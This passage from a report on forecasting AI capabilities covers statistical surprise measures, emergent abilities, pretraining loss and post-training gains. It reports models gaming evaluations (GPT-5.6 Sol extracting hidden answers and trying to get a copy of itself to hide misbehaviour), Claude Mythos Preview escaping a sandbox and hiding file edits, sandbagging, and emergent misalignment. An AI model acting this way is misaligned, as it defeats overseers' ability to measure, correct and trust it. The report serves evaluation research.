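| IMO gold in July 2025 | 2.3% (5.4 bits) | 8.6% (3.5 bits) |

The superforecasters' surprisals for the four outcomes add up to 15 bits, equivalent to a 1-in-32,000 event, and the experts' add up to 9 bits, or 1 in 500. These totals overstate the surprise because adding surprisals assumes the outcomes were independent, and they were not. Whatever makes a model better at competition problems tends to help it with the rest.

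Surprisal is also misleading for an exact score. The philosophical paper *What Makes Something Surprising?* points out that unexpected things are not always surprising, and gives its own abstract as an example. Readers had no reason to expect it to have exactly 190 words, but they don't find that surprising. Likewise, if the cyber suite has 200 tasks, exactly 60 successes is the developer's best guess but has a probability of only about 3 percent, or 5 bits. The developer should instead calculate the chance of a score at least as high as the one it got, which for 60 successes is about one half, or 1 bit.

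### Why 1 in 2,000 is too confident

The distance of 3.3 standard deviations comes directly from the developer's recorded numbers, apart from the choice of scale. The chance of 1 in 2,000 relies much more heavily on the normal curve, whose thin tails make large misses almost impossible. Many real errors have fat tails, so large misses happen far more often than the curve predicts.

*Not Normal* (Bailey, 2016) compared 41,000 published measurements of 3,200 quantities to see how often two measurements of the same quantity disagreed by more than their stated uncertainties should allow. In medicine and in particle physics, about 7 percent of comparisons differed by more than three times the combined uncertainty, against 0.27 percent expected under a normal distribution. A Student-t distribution with two to three degrees of freedom fitted far better. Its curve resembles the normal one in the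 middle but falls away much more slowly at the sides.

If the developer keeps its interval of 20 to 42 percent but gives the forecast a Student-t shape with three degrees of freedom, the chance of scoring 55 percent or more rises from 1 in 2,000 to about 1 in 110. With two degrees of freedom, it is about 1 in 70. Bailey studied disagreements between measurements, not failed forecasts, so these figures only illustrate how much the probability depends on the tails. But a forecast of a new model's ability is at least as open to unknown errors as a particle measurement, so it would be odd if its tails were thinner.

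Early forecasts of AI benchmarks missed by a long way. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a 2021 forecast that the best model would score 12.7 percent on MATH by June 2022. Many of the forecasters thought a score above 20 percent was extremely unlikely, but the actual score was 50.3 percent. In log-odds, that is about 3.6 times as far from the forecast as the 20 percent mark. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, reports that the best-calibrated predictions in the same forecasting project came from the crowd on the website Metaculus and from Jacob Steinhardt, the machine-learning researcher who ran the project. The superforecasters underestimated progress the most.

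An interval can also be too narrow from the start. *Predictive Credit* (2026) found that forecast intervals meant to contain 80 percent of the results of machine-learning experiments contained only 46 to 54 percent. Supplying extra context widened the intervals by about 21 percent on average but did not detectably increase the share of results they contained. People make the same mistake when they estimate quantities from noisy data. In an experiment with 14 participants, *Measure-Observe-Remeasure* (2024) found that about 70 percent of the participants' intervals contained the true answer, when 95 percent should have.

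If forecast errors follow a normal curve, an 80 percent interval that holds only half the results is too narrow by a factor of about 1.9. If the developer of the cyber model was equally overconfident, the model's result was only 1.7 standard deviations above the forecast, and the chance of a result at least that high was about 1 in 24. One result isn't enough to tell whether the model improved unusually fast or the staff set their range too narrow. Either way, the score was above the developer's recorded interval and well above what it had planned for.

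### Testing many abilities at once

Developers test a new model on dozens of things. Even if their forecasts are perfect in the statistical sense, some results will fall outside the intervals by chance. A 90 percent interval leaves 5 percent of the probability above its upper bound. A perfectly calibrated developer with 40 independent forecasts should therefore expect two results above the bound each time, and the chance of at least one is

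1 − 0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 0.87

If the developer logged every one of them as a surprise, nearly nine models in ten would come with an entry.

The developer could instead log only results with a forecast probability below 1 in 1,000. The probability of at least one entry then falls to 1 − 0.999⁴⁰, or about 4 percent. For the cyber suite, this bar is a score of about 53 percent, so a score of 55 would be logged. A score of 50 would not, although it is 20 points above the forecast and could be high enough to matter for safety. A strict bar also depends entirely on the tail of the distribution, where the forecast is least reliable. If the developer's intervals were as overconfident as those in *Predictive Credit*, the chance of passing the 1-in-1,000 bar would be about 5 percent per forecast. The developer would then have an 88 percent chance of at least one entry, about the same as a calibrated developer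 that logged everything above the 90 percent interval.

The calculation also assumes that the 40 results are independent, which they rarely are. A better post-training method can raise scores on many tests together. An average of two results per model still exceed the bound, but they come in clusters, with none for several models and then fifteen for one. Such a cluster is evidence of little more than the staff misjudging one common cause.

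Combining tests reduces the problem. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts many benchmarks on a single scale, so a forecaster predicts one number instead of dozens. It reports that a forecast of this number made in September 2024 would have slightly underestimated the progress that followed. But a combined score can hide a jump in one ability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that specific capabilities can emerge unpredictably while overall performance improves steadily, and that researchers disagree about how unpredictable these jumps are. So a developer worried about hacking needs a separate forecast for it.

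Chance results of this kind are false alarms in that they give no reason to think the developer forecasts badly, but the model's score may still be real. If the score is above a capability threshold, the developer needs stronger safeguards, even if the forecast was merely unlucky.

### Faults in the test

A score can also exceed the forecast because the measurement is flawed, and leaked test questions are a familiar example. Suppose a fifth of the cyber tasks appeared in the training data with their solutions, and the model solves all of these and 30 percent of the others, as forecast. It will score 44 percent, just above the upper bound. For it to score 55 percent this way, about 36 percent of the tasks must have leaked. Testers can check for leaks by writing new tasks of the same difficulty. They can also use a newly held contest such as the IMO, because no model released before the contest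 can have trained on its problems.

Changing the test set-up has the same effect. The site MathArena gave the 2025 IMO problems to models that were already public. For each answer, the model produced 32 attempts and judged them against one another in a knockout. According to Epoch AI, this used ten to a hundred times as much inference compute as a single attempt, and MathArena's testers said it raised performance significantly. A developer that changes its set-up this way can also test its previous model with the new set-up. If the previous model's score rises by a similar amount, the set-up accounts for most of the difference.

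Picking the best of several runs inflates the score as well. If a model has a 55 percent chance on each of 200 tasks, chance moves the score by about 3.5 points from run to run, and the best of five runs averages about 4 points too high. *The Capability Frontier* (2026), by researchers at the companies Martian and ThoughtWorks and at the University of Oxford, warns of this error and of the opposite one, in which a single run of a single model understates what people could achieve by choosing the best model and the best answer for each question. Across 21 models and 16 benchmarks, the paper estimates that perfect choices would cut the error rate by 82 percent at the same cost. That is an upper limit, because nobody can always choose correctly.

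Cheating is harder to correct for. In June 2026, METR (2026) published its attempt to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR defines cheating as getting a better score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. It detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. In others, it included exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests.

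The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR scored those attempts. When METR counted them as failures, its usual practice, the model's 50 percent time horizon was about 11.3 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Excluding them removed all the data for several long tasks and gave an estimate of 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. If the horizon doubles every four months, the gap between the lowest and highest estimates equals about a year and a half of progress. Someone who had forecast 8 to 30 hours would have been right under the first method and very surprised under the other two.

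METR did not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* compared the problem to a bathroom scale that reads 130 pounds when someone is barefoot and more than 3,000 when they wear boots. From the long-term trend and other benchmark scores OpenAI had shared, METR concluded that the model's software and research abilities were not significantly beyond the best existing ones. OpenAI had the right to review the post before publication, but METR says it did not change its conclusions as a result.

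METR's reasoning is sensible, but a developer should be careful about copying it. If staff reject a high score because it's far above the trend, they will reject true surprises too. METR had separate evidence that its measurement had failed, because it had caught the model cheating. A developer should look for such evidence after every result, including expected ones. It could log a high score provisionally and add a note if it finds a fault, so that a result's inclusion in the log doesn't depend on the check.

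The developer may also learn something from a failed test. A model that breaks into the scoring system has shown some skill at finding and exploiting flaws, though not that it can do long software tasks. METR thinks that prompts and task wording also affect how often models cheat, so a count of cheating attempts doesn't measure hacking skill by itself. If nobody had forecast the behaviour, it may still be a surprise about hacking, even while the model's time horizon remains unknown.

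### Surprises that nobody could have scored

All of these measures need a forecast. Zvi Lanir, who studied strategic surprise, distinguished situational surprise, in which a known quantity takes an unlikely value, from fundamental surprise, in which nobody had thought to ask the question. The cyber result of 55 percent is a situational surprise, because the staff had the test and their forecast gave a small but positive probability to 55. If a model that they had tested only on software and biology turned out to be able to identify anonymous authors from their writing style, that would be a fundamental surprise, because nobody had written a test for that ability or thought to predict it.

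Situational surprises are easier to recover from than fundamental ones. In *Intelligence and the "Unknown Unknown"*, Bar (2025), a former Israeli intelligence officer, gives the Yom Kippur War of 1973 as an example of a situational surprise. Israel was watching the Egyptian and Syrian armies closely and had ample signs of an attack, but it mistook their movements for an exercise. Once the war started, it could use the intelligence sources it already had. The atomic bomb was a fundamental surprise for Japan's leaders, who knew of the technology but had judged it infeasible. Bar argues that recovering from a fundamental surprise takes much longer because the sources and expertise don't exist yet. Similarly, a developer can rerun a known test the same day it gets a surprising score, but it may need weeks to build a test for an ability it had never considered.

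Sharkey, Foster and colleagues (2022), in *A Framework for Operations Research Model Use in Resilience to Fundamental Surprise Events*, explain why formulas can't identify fundamental surprises. Modellers must describe an event's characteristics before they can put it into a mathematical model, and an event described in advance is situational by definition. The position in a distribution, the standardised error and the surprisal have the same limit, because each needs a probability for the outcome, and no one assigns a probability to an outcome they haven't thought of. So a developer can recognise a fundamental surprise only by judgement, for instance by checking whether any forecast or test plan mentioned the ability before somebody noticed it.

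Wears and Webb (2014), in *Fundamental On Situational Surprise*, list Lanir's other signs that a surprise is fundamental rather than situational. A fundamental surprise contradicts basic beliefs about how things work, while a situational one fits them. Advance information would prevent a situational surprise, but in the fundamental case that information is itself the surprise. Fundamental surprises are also much harder to learn from.

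Their case is a hospital whose computer systems failed for 67 hours. A piece of network hardware broke, and because the hospital had had a similar failure 13 years earlier, its managers saw the event as familiar bad luck. But the systems wouldn't restart because of software left over from an abandoned project, which had also changed the permissions on the start-up files without the IT staff's knowledge. The hospital's review collected 104 lessons, most of them local and technical. The more disturbing lesson, that the staff had not understood their own system, stayed mainly within the IT department.

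Woods, Dekker and colleagues describe the same tendency to attribute a fundamental surprise to local causes, and so to deny that anything needs to change. They mention people who heard about a fire overseas and thought it irrelevant until they had one of their own. A developer could make this mistake with a new ability by adding one test to its list and correcting one forecast. That fixes the particular gap, but doesn't explain why nobody on the staff had thought of the ability, or show what else they have missed. *Surprise Theory*, which is about infrastructure, separates both kinds of surprise from normal variation and argues that each calls for people to correct different beliefs. After normal variation, a forecaster may have nothing to correct. A situational surprise may call for a wider forecast interval, and a fundamental one for a new idea of what the models can do.

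### Scores below the forecast

A result can also fall well below the interval. If the cyber model had scored 12 percent, it would have been about 3.5 standard deviations below the forecast of 30, roughly as far below as 55 percent was above. A developer is likely to welcome a low score on a dangerous ability because the model then seems safer to release. But the forecast is evidence too, and a large gap between score and forecast should make the developer doubt the test as well as the prediction.

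A result may fall short of its forecast because the forecast was too high, as OpenAI's was for GPT-4 on the easiest group of programming problems. The training run could also have had a fault, the test software could have crashed, or the model may have refused the tasks. Scoring rules can lower a result too. METR's lowest figure for GPT-5.6 Sol counts every cheating attempt as a failure, though the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly.

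Poor elicitation is another common explanation. Epoch AI mentions a professor who claimed to have achieved a gold-medal performance at the IMO with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro by building software around the model, without further training. Nobody had independently verified the claim. The same model had fallen well short of gold in MathArena's tests, even with the knockout procedure. If the claim is right, a developer that relied on those tests would have badly underestimated what users could do with the model.

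The most worrying possibility is sandbagging, in which a model recognises a test and deliberately does worse than it could. METR did not report this in GPT-5.6 Sol, but it observed that the model had substantial awareness of its situation and reasoned about the test environment, as a model would need to do to underperform on purpose. In some of the incidents that OpenAI shared, the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR warned that if future models showed much less bad behaviour, they might have learned to evade detection. A sudden drop in a dangerous-capability score should raise the same suspicion.

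The developer can't tell from the score alone which explanation is right. It can start by checking the software, then put more effort into elicitation, including brief fine-tuning on similar tasks. If a small amount of training brings the score up to the forecast, the model probably had most of the ability already, although that doesn't show whether the model was holding back or the testers were prompting it badly. To tell these apart, the developer can compare the model's test results with its performance on ordinary work for staff, where it has less reason to think that anyone is measuring it. If the model is good at finding flaws in the company's own code but does badly on a test of the same skill, the developer should investigate before treating the low score as reassuring.

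## How unforecast abilities arise in training, fine-tuning and longer reasoning

An unforecast ability can appear while a developer pretrains a model, after it fine-tunes the model, or when it gives the finished model more computation and better tools, and forecasts fail differently in each case.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022), in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, described how a model's loss falls smoothly as developers add compute, data and parameters, yet a particular skill can appear suddenly. In one of their examples, the version of OpenAI's GPT-3 with 13 billion parameters got about 8 percent of three-digit addition problems right, and the version with 175 billion got 80 percent. Anyone extrapolating from the smaller versions would have expected the largest to be bad at adding.

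Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) gave the phenomenon its usual name in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that it could not have been predicted by extending the smaller models' results. They collected many examples in which scores stayed near chance over a wide range of sizes and then rose sharply. They also noted that tests that give credit only for a complete, exact answer might hide gradual improvement in these examples.

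Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) made that doubt their main claim in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* GPT-3 models had seemed to improve abruptly on some arithmetic problems, but the improvement was smooth when the researchers scored each answer by how many changes it would need to become correct. When they tested the smaller models on many more problems, those models did better than chance, though at rates so low that a short test would usually show zero. In BIG-Bench, a large public collection of tests, more than 92 percent of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules, both of which mark an answer as either right or wrong. The researchers also made image-processing networks seem to gain abilities suddenly by choosing a suitable scoring rule.

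Some arithmetic shows how this happens. If a task has n steps, any mistake ruins the result, and the model gets each step right with probability p independently of the others, then

P(success) = pⁿ

The table applies this to a task of 20 steps. The last column shows the task length at which the same model would succeed half the time.

| Accuracy on each step | Success on a 20-step task | Steps it can manage half the time |
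|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1% | about 3 |
| 90% | 12% | about 7 |
| 95% | 36% | about 14 |
| 98% | 67% | about 34 |

Accuracy on each step climbs steadily, while the success rate on the whole task rises from almost zero to two in three. A developer with only 50 such tasks could easily miss the early part of the rise, because a model with 80 percent accuracy per step has a 56 percent chance of failing all 50.

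But an attacker who completes 19 of the 20 steps needed to break into a network has not broken in. A developer worried about harm should therefore care about success on the whole task, and the sudden rise in that score is real even if the model's underlying skill grew gradually. Schaeffer and colleagues give a reason to think the rise was predictable. If it comes from steady progress on the steps, a developer can anticipate it by scoring each step separately.

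How far ahead a developer can forecast success on a long task depends on how precisely it can forecast accuracy on each step, because small errors compound. If the staff expect 95 percent accuracy per step, give or take two points, their forecast for the 20-step task runs from 23 to 54 percent. The steps are also unlikely to be equally hard. A model that manages 19 steps with 95 percent accuracy but can't do the twentieth will never complete the task. Once it learns the twentieth step equally well, its success rate jumps to 36 percent, though its average accuracy per step rises only from about 90 to 95 percent.

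In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) found that on some tasks, models did no better than guessing until their pretraining loss fell below a certain level, and then improved. This happened even with smoothly varying measures, so scoring rules don't fully explain the jumps. Models of different sizes with the same loss did about equally well, which suggests that loss is a better guide to ability than size. However, they located each threshold by training models past it, and the level differed from task to task.

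In the LessWrong discussion of Schaeffer's paper, *Are emergent abilities of large language models a mirage*, one commenter accepted that the loss would continue along its straight line but did not know at what perplexity a model could reorganise a codebase on its own. A loss graph is of little use for safety planning unless someone can connect it to concrete tasks.

The 2025 and 2026 methods for forecasting benchmark accuracy can predict gradual improvement, but only when smaller models already show some of the ability. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (late 2024), Snell, Wallace and colleagues tried to get round this limit by fine-tuning small models on the task, which brought out the ability at a smaller scale than usual. By varying the amount of fine-tuning data, they estimated how large a model would have to be to show the ability without fine-tuning. In some cases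 they correctly predicted whether a model with up to four times the compute would have it. That gives useful warning about the next model, though perhaps not the one after it, and only for tasks the developer has chosen in advance.

### OpenAI's pretraining losses

*GPT 4.5*, a set of notes on a discussion among OpenAI staff, reports one of them saying that developers can predict a model's loss, but that a lower loss makes the model more intelligent in "intangible, amazing, mysterious ways". The staff trust losses measured on OpenAI's internal code because the code isn't public.

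In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, the November 2026 post in which OpenAI published its series of losses, Pachocki listed the losses alongside the abilities that appeared with them. The middle column below gives e^(−L) for each loss L, which is the typical probability (the geometric mean) that a model assigned to the correct next token.

| Pretraining loss | Typical probability of the correct token | What Pachocki associates with it |
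|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Fluent conversation, the basis of the first ChatGPT |
| About 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Productive step-by-step reasoning, which OpenAI then developed into reasoning models |
| Below 0.8 | Over 45% | Transformative abilities in fields such as cybersecurity and mathematics |
| About 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | About 50% | Further transformative abilities, which he can't name |

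The mathematics result is the clearest surprise in the series. OpenAI had been testing its models on unsolved problems for more than a year, and when it moved to one with a loss of about 0.76, that model began to solve them one after another. Pachocki wrote that staff who had worked in mathematics found it deeply surreal to watch the answers appear. OpenAI had both the loss and a suitable test, but his post contains no earlier forecast for the test, so outsiders can't tell how much the result differed from what staff had expected.

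His prediction about the next window is unusual because he expects something transformative at a loss between 0.68 and 0.70 but doesn't know what it will be. He says of the new abilities that "we may not be testing for them today". In Lanir's terms, he is expecting a fundamental surprise. He also expects models to become more aware of when they are being trained or tested, and today's methods of checking their alignment to work less well. If he's right, the tests would become less reliable as the need for them grows.

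The window may be close. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), a METR post, fits two straight lines to OpenAI's 13 models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, then about seven times as fast, by 0.156 a year, after a break in February 2026. At the faster rate, a developer would go from 0.76 to the window in roughly five or six months, compared with about three years at the slower rate. Extending the old trend in January 2026 would therefore have given a much later date.

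OpenAI's staff may have been much less surprised by the acceleration. Pachocki attributes it mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and less to the automation of research. The LessWrong user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, similarly argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research all at once on hardware it already had. Gw regards this as the default explanation and criticises METR for leaving it out. If gw is right, people inside the company could largely have foreseen the break in the trend, though the abilities that came with it could still have surprised them.

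### Problems with loss as a warning

Loss is an average per token, so it depends on how a developer cuts text into tokens. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI. Using more tokens makes each one easier to predict. For example, if two hypothetical models have the same total error of 990 over a passage, and one developer divides it into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,300, the first reports a loss of 0.99 and the second 0.76. On OpenAI's table, those values separate the first ChatGPT from the model that solved open problems. This is easy to correct, as OpenAI staff said in reply to the criticism, because developers can divide the total error by the number of bytes instead. Microsoft avoided the problem by testing its MAI-2 model on OpenAI's held-out code with OpenAI's tokeniser, and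 reported a loss of 0.819.

The choice of text is harder to correct for. OpenAI measures its loss on code, so a developer could lower the loss by raising the share of code in its training data. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, mentions that share as one of the things large developers work on. *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, which compares training recipes and datasets from 2019 to 2025, rejects loss on a fixed dataset as a way to compare its models for a related reason: they were trained on different data. Pachocki left GPT-2 and GPT-3 off the chart because they had seen so little code that predicting it would have been a poor measure of them.

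OpenAI's held-out set is also small, as the company acknowledges, and the argument depends on small differences, such as the one between 0.80 and 0.76. Every model predicts the same code, so a hard passage is hard for all of them, and much of the random error cancels out in comparisons between models. But if the sample isn't typical of the work people want models to do, the whole series will be off in the same direction. Raschka would like to see the losses plotted against training compute. Without the compute figures, nobody outside OpenAI can check whether any of these models reached the loss that a scaling law would have predicted for it.

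Post-training is the most serious gap in using loss to track abilities. Pachocki concedes that step-by-step reasoning drastically increases what a model can do without reducing its loss. A developer watching only the loss would have seen little change in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. In a comment on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman adds that a developer under a limit on loss could deliberately worsen its model's measured loss while hardly harming the abilities it cares about. Davidmanheim agrees that this would be trivial but thinks loss is harder to game than most other measures.

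Nobody knows the irreducible loss, or floor, either. If it is 0.50, cutting the loss from 0.76 to 0.70 removes 23 percent of the avoidable error. If it is 0.65, the same cut removes 55 percent. Pachocki expects smaller improvements to bring larger leaps in ability as models approach the floor, so a developer that knows how much ability usually comes with a 0.05 fall in loss can't assume that the next 0.05 will bring the same amount.

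These objections apply most strongly to using loss as a common limit across companies. Inside one company, with a fixed tokeniser and a fixed test set, staff can still use loss to decide when to start looking for abilities they haven't thought of, though not where to look.

### Claude Mythos Preview

A dangerous ability grew out of general training in Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. Anthropic (2026) reported in the model's system card "a striking leap" on many benchmarks over Claude Opus 4.6, released two months earlier. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, the score rose from 80.8 to 93.9 percent, so the model failed on about a third as many problems. In the forum thread *Claude Mythos system card preview*, a commenter who had been estimating time horizons from this benchmark said they had been unsure that 93.9 percent was possible, because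 some of the problems are faulty.

The model's hacking ability alarmed people. FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) summarises the findings of Anthropic's red team, the staff who look for dangerous abilities. Working autonomously, the model found thousands of serious and previously unknown vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One, in the operating system OpenBSD, was 27 years old. The model also found and exploited a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD that let it run its own code on the machine remotely. When researchers put it in a restricted environment and told it to try to get out, it chained together several flaws, reached the internet and emailed one of them. In another test, it edited files it wasn't supposed to touch and hid the change from the file history.

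Anthropic says that it did not explicitly train the model to do this. Its red team writes that the skills "emerged as a downstream consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy". *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, a newsletter article, makes the broader claim that Anthropic did not train the model on security-related tasks. But a model that learns to write and debug software sees many security flaws and their fixes, even if nobody trains it to break into systems. Anthropic's narrower statement is compatible with this exposure, which makes the result easier to understand.

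Outside evidence partly supports the claim of a large advance. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one index and found a major advance in developing exploits, the code or inputs that turn a flaw into an attack. Those benchmarks mostly measure exploit development, so they are weaker evidence of whether the model had improved as much at finding flaws. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* compares the model's general ability with the earlier trend and estimates that Anthropic made at least half a year's normal progress in two months.

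It is harder to establish whether Anthropic was surprised, because no forecast of the model's cyber scores from before the tests seems to be public. *Overview*, an unofficial summary of the system card, reports that Anthropic compared the model with the trend in a capabilities index and found the slope 1.86 to 4.3 times as steep as before, depending on where it placed the break in the trend. Anthropic attributed the change to human research, not to AI doing the research. This comparison doesn't show what anyone had expected, because staff could have drawn the trend line after they knew the result, and the range of estimates is wide.

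Anthropic does forecast some results. METR staff examined its research from August to October 2026, and their report lists forecasts for the metrics of future models among the material Anthropic showed them. uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reproduces the report in German. Anthropic was allowed to redact non-public information and removed much of the evidence that METR found most informative. By the autumn, then, Anthropic was making forecasts that outsiders could in principle have checked, but this doesn't show that it had forecast Mythos Preview's hacking skills in the spring.

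Others had foreseen the mechanism. *AI 2027*, a scenario that forecasters published in April 2025, described an AI whose training in coding and web browsing also made it a good hacker. FutureSearch, whose staff had worked on the scenario's timelines and thought the scenario far-fetched, now says this detail came close to reality. Developers had also been testing models for cyber skills for years. The surprise in Mythos Preview was therefore how large the gain was and how soon it came. In June, Anthropic reported that its next model, Mythos 5, was only modestly better at cyber tasks than Mythos Preview, so a forecaster who had simply extended the April jump would have predicted too large a gain.

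### Cheap gains after pretraining

After pretraining, a model may know enough to solve a problem but still give a plausible wrong answer, because wrong answers are common in its training text. According to Raschka, pretraining supplies the knowledge, post-training lets the model access it, and the surrounding software lets the model apply it. Accessing existing knowledge takes far less training than acquiring it, so a short fine-tuning run can produce results that look like those of a much larger model.

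Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) tried to measure these effects on one scale in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. They covered better prompts, tools such as a web browser, software that lets a model plan and check its work, methods for choosing among several answers, and fine-tuning on better data. For each they estimated a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a developer would have had to increase training compute to get the same improvement. If each tenfold increase in compute adds 20 points to a score, and a new method adds 14, the gain is

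10^(14/20) ≈ 5

or five times the compute. Most of the methods they surveyed were worth more than a fivefold increase in training compute on the relevant benchmark, and some more than twentyfold. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1 percent of what the original training had cost.

These figures are estimates from published results on the models of 2023, not from new experiments. The gains differed between tasks and need not add up, since two methods may fix the same weakness. Leading developers now also run large reinforcement-learning stages that use far more compute than the fine-tuning in the survey. Even so, the survey shows how a developer could miss such gains. If it tests its model only after each doubling of training compute, a method that adds 1 percent to that compute would not trigger a new test, even if the model improved as if the compute had more than quadrupled.

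Long tasks make this worse because errors compound. If fine-tuning halves the error rate per step from 10 percent to 5, success on a 20-step task triples from 12 to 36 percent. Small habits, such as reading an error message before trying again, matter a great deal, and a developer can teach one with a modest number of examples. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues trained models to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password. Fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations was often enough to restore the full ability without the password. Because these models were trained to hide skills, the experiment shows what fine-tuning can recover, not how much hidden ability most models have.

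Larger changes in post-training can shift a developer's whole trend, as happened in Epoch AI's index when reasoning models arrived. In a 2026 comment on the thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), the blogger nostalgebraist noted that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. nostalgebraist attributes both accelerations to the move to large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, which the companies made at different times. Many others credit Anthropic's later acceleration to coding agents that speed up its research. If nostalgebraist is right, Anthropic's forecasters already had OpenAI's acceleration, a year earlier, as a precedent for how much the method would add.

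### Narrow training that changes behaviour broadly

Fine-tuning can also change a model's behavior on topics absent from the training examples. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant responded to coding requests with insecure code and did not tell the user about the flaws. On a set of selected questions unrelated to code, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20 percent of the time, including claims that AIs should enslave humans and advice that would have harmed the person asking. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to these questions.

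The researchers fine-tuned another copy on the same flawed code, but changed the requests so that the user asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a class on security. That copy did not become misaligned, which suggests that the flawed code alone was not the cause. The first copy seems to have learned something about the kind of assistant that would deceive a user and applied it elsewhere. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) supports this explanation. They identified patterns of activity inside the model that correspond to characters, including a toxic one that became more active after such training. Fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples largely undid the misalignment.

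The researchers had also surveyed experts before the original paper came out, and the result proved highly unexpected, according to *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo and colleagues, 2025). Asking people beforehand is valuable because readers who know the result can easily think they would have guessed that a model trained to deceive programmers would become malicious in general. Turner and colleagues then produced the same effect in models as small as half a billion parameters, so a developer could have discovered it with little compute if anyone had thought to look.

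This was a surprise in behaviour, not ability. GPT-4o could already write a sentence about enslaving humanity, and the training changed how often it did so. A developer that logs only test scores above its forecast would not record this case. As with Mythos Preview, where the developers saw a similar spread from coding to hacking, training aimed at one thing changed another.

### More computation from the same model

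The last source of surprises is longer reasoning, which doesn't change the model itself. Each step that a reasoning model writes out becomes input for the next, so the model can do more work on a problem than it could in a single reply. It can also notice a mistake and go back. Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *s1: Simple test-time scaling* by adding the word "Wait" whenever their model tried to stop reasoning, which made it continue. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics contest, rose from 50 to 57 percent. That is a gain of two questions out of 30, too few to read much into its exact size.

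Tools and retries can help much more when the model gets feedback as it works. The model in the first row of the table above gets 80 percent of steps right and finishes 1 percent of 20-step tasks. With up to three tries at the whole task, its chance of finishing rises to only 3 percent. If a tool instead shows whether each step worked, and the model can try each step up to three times, its accuracy per step becomes 1 − 0.2³, or 99.2 percent, and it finishes 85 percent of tasks. On average, it attempts only about a quarter more steps than a model that never failed. Reaching 85 percent by restarting the whole task would take about 165 tries. Real tasks rarely give such clear feedback, but software often does, since a program either runs or produces an error. That may be one reason why hacking and programming scores can rise sharply when testers improve the tools.

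In *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute measured how larger token budgets affect AI cyberattacks. It ran seven models with different token limits on a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to compromise fully, and on a shorter attack against an industrial control system. Progress rose with the logarithm of the budget. Going from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59 percent, with no sign of levelling off and no special skill needed from the person running the model. At 10 million tokens, the best model of February 2026 completed 9.8 steps on average. A forecast of about ten steps would have been accurate for a tester who stopped there, but an attacker who used 100 million tokens could have got considerably further with the same model.

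A developer can't tell from a model's score at one budget how much a larger budget will add, because very different models can have the same score. Suppose two models each solve 30 percent of a set of tasks in one attempt. The first always solves the same 30 percent and never solves the rest, while the second has a 30 percent chance on every task. With ten independent attempts and a reliable way to recognise success, the first model still scores 30 percent and the second scores about 97 percent. A developer can tell them apart by running each task several times and recording the results task by task, which costs little. If it keeps only the average, it loses the information it needs to forecast performance at a higher budget.

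Budgets and tools can also change the apparent trend across models. The only measure on which Epoch AI found no acceleration was an index built from WeirdML, a machine-learning test that gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning hasn't concentrated on such constrained conditions. A developer that relied on this test to track its models would have missed the acceleration that appeared under looser limits.

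Forecasting across query budgets has had some success. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) studied behaviours too rare to appear in an ordinary test, such as giving instructions for a dangerous chemical. They estimated each prompt's probability of producing the behaviour and found that the largest of these probabilities grew in a regular way as they tried more prompts. This let them use small tests to forecast the risk at up to a thousand times as many queries. Most capability forecasts extend much less far, and this range is useful for a model that millions of people will use. But the method extends a small measured probability, so the developer must already know which behaviour to measure. The developer would also have to repeat the measurements after adding a new tool or raising the reasoning limit, because either would change the probabilities.

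## Rules in other industries that are triggered by a wrong prediction

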